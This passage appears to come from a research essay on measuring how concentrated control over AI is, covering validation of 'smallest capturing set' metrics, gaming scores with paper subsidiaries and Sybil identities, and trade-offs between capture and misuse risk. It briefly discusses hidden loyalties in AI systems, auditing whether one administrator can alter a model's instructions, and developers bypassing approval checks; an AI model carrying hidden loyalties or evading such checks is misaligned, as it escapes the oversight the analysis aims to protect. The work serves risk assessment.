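Researchers could use the capture of other institutions as a stand-in outcome and test whether smallest capturing sets predict it. In March 2022, hackers took more than $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain used mainly for gaming. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers used a single vulnerability to compromise five of Ronin's eight validators, the computers that approve transactions. If each validator has one vote, five make a majority, so a count of validators would have put the threshold coalition at five. A fault tree that included the shared vulnerability would have given a smallest set of one.

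This case is easy to explain afterwards, but an analyst might not have known about the weakness beforehand. A fair test would use only information available before the attack and include institutions that nobody captured. Researchers could take a sample of broadcasters, election commissions and blockchains, calculate the HHI and the smallest capturing set for each, and see which measure better predicts capture over the next five years. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how minimal cut sets can also help explain why a failure happened, which would be useful for classifying past cases.

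Such a study would have to be large. Suppose capture happens to 10 per cent of institutions with small capturing sets and 5 per cent of those with large ones. Researchers would need about 430 institutions of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A positive result would be good evidence that the method works for institutions run by people, but it would not give the probability of capture for AI developers. The data would also leave out any capture that stayed secret.

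**Structured expert judgement.** Experts could estimate the inputs that nobody can observe, such as how often a link would work. In a sound procedure, they would answer separately, give their reasons, compare answers and then revise their own. The organisers would also ask questions they already know the answers to, to find out which experts' estimates deserve more weight.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as a continuing problem. Specialists who are accurate on familiar questions may also not be accurate about coups. But they may not need to agree on a precise figure. For countries A and B at the 60 per cent threshold, they would only have to judge whether the link works more than 1.5 per cent of the time. Their answers could show where informed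 people disagree and which disagreements affect the ranking, but agreement among them would not prove them right.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail, and that this assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly. This is less of a problem when mapping who commands whom, because contracts, share registers and access logs record much of that information. It is still a serious problem for hidden loyalties, because analysts can't include a link in a fault tree if nobody suspects it exists.

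Analysts could publish a tree and the predictions it implies before anyone tests them. For example, they might predict with 80 per cent confidence that one administrator at a company can't change a model's instructions alone. An auditor would then run a harmless test. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong), so this prediction would score 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. A lower average over many predictions is better. Two teams could also build trees for the same country independently. If one found a smallest set of one and the other a smallest set of four, the method would not yet be reliable enough to publish.

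Such tests can establish whether the map of control is accurate and whether refusals work under the conditions tested, but not how often a faction will attempt capture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that evidence for one step towards an AI catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway.

### Splitting on paper

Companies or governments might try to improve the score without dispersing control. If each of B's two firms split its chips equally among five subsidiaries, the HHI would fall from 5,000 to 1,000. At the 60 per cent threshold, the smallest capturing set would also appear to grow from two to six, unless the analyst traced each subsidiary to its parent.

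Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) recounts John Douceur's proof that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies participants or each participant has to expend resources to prove a separate identity. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) concludes that good decentralisation is almost impossible when extra identities cost nothing. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not merge accounts controlled by one attacker.

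AI capacity is partly protected because chips are expensive. Inventing ten subsidiaries doesn't give a firm any more computing power. Countries also have company registers and auditors that can certify who owns what. But a faction leading the government might control the register, so someone independent of the government would have to check it.

The measure can also remove the reward for secrecy by treating all capacity with unverified controllers as if one actor held it. Suppose a country has ten firms with 10 per cent each, and a faction needs 60 per cent, so it would have to capture six firms. If four of the firms can't show who controls them, the analyst counts them as one, and the smallest capturing set falls to three. This is deliberately pessimistic and could be unfair to a firm with innocent reasons for privacy, so the analyst should publish both figures.

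A company could just as easily invent a veto by creating a safety committee whose members the chief executive appoints and dismisses. The rule in step 4 excludes such a committee, regardless of its charter. NASA warns engineers that an analysis is futile if it becomes a matter of filling in forms. If a regulator attached penalties to the score, companies would have more reason to meet the requirements only on paper.

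Policymakers might make real but unwise changes to improve a score. Paruolo and colleagues mention the risk that a policymaker might merge universities because a popular league table rewards size. A government could similarly break up an AI developer to lower the HHI, but leave both halves dependent on the same provider. Even thorough checking would not reveal a secret agreement between otherwise separate owners, so the smallest capturing set is best read as an upper limit on how many actors a faction needs.

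### When dispersal raises other risks

Spreading AI among more actors can also increase dangers other than capture. Each additional holder of a dangerous model might misuse it or let thieves copy it. More competition may also push developers to release systems before they are safe. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

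The table illustrates the trade-off with invented figures. All holders are the same size, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture and a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious misuse incident. The faction needs more than half of capacity.

| Holders | Chance of capture | Chance of at least one misuse incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% |
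| 9 | 0.09% | 8.6% |

If capture and misuse were equally bad, three or five holders would be better than one or nine. If capture were ten times as bad, nine would be the best of the four. The choice therefore depends on a judgement about how bad capture is compared with misuse, which can't be derived from any measure of concentration. Racing could also change the figures, because a developer with eight rivals might take less care than one with two.

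Adding misuse and racing to a capture score would only hide this judgement in the weights. Sienicki and Sienicki argue against combining misuse, competitive deployment and other pathways into one risk equation, because the pathways have different causes and may need different safeguards. A government should therefore see a separate estimate for each pathway, calculated for the same proposed change.

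Some changes reduce exposure to capture without adding any holders of models or chips. In country A, requiring the key-holder's approval cut the risk from 11 to 1.8 per cent. But independent approval can slow legitimate work, so a developer in a race would have a reason to bypass it.
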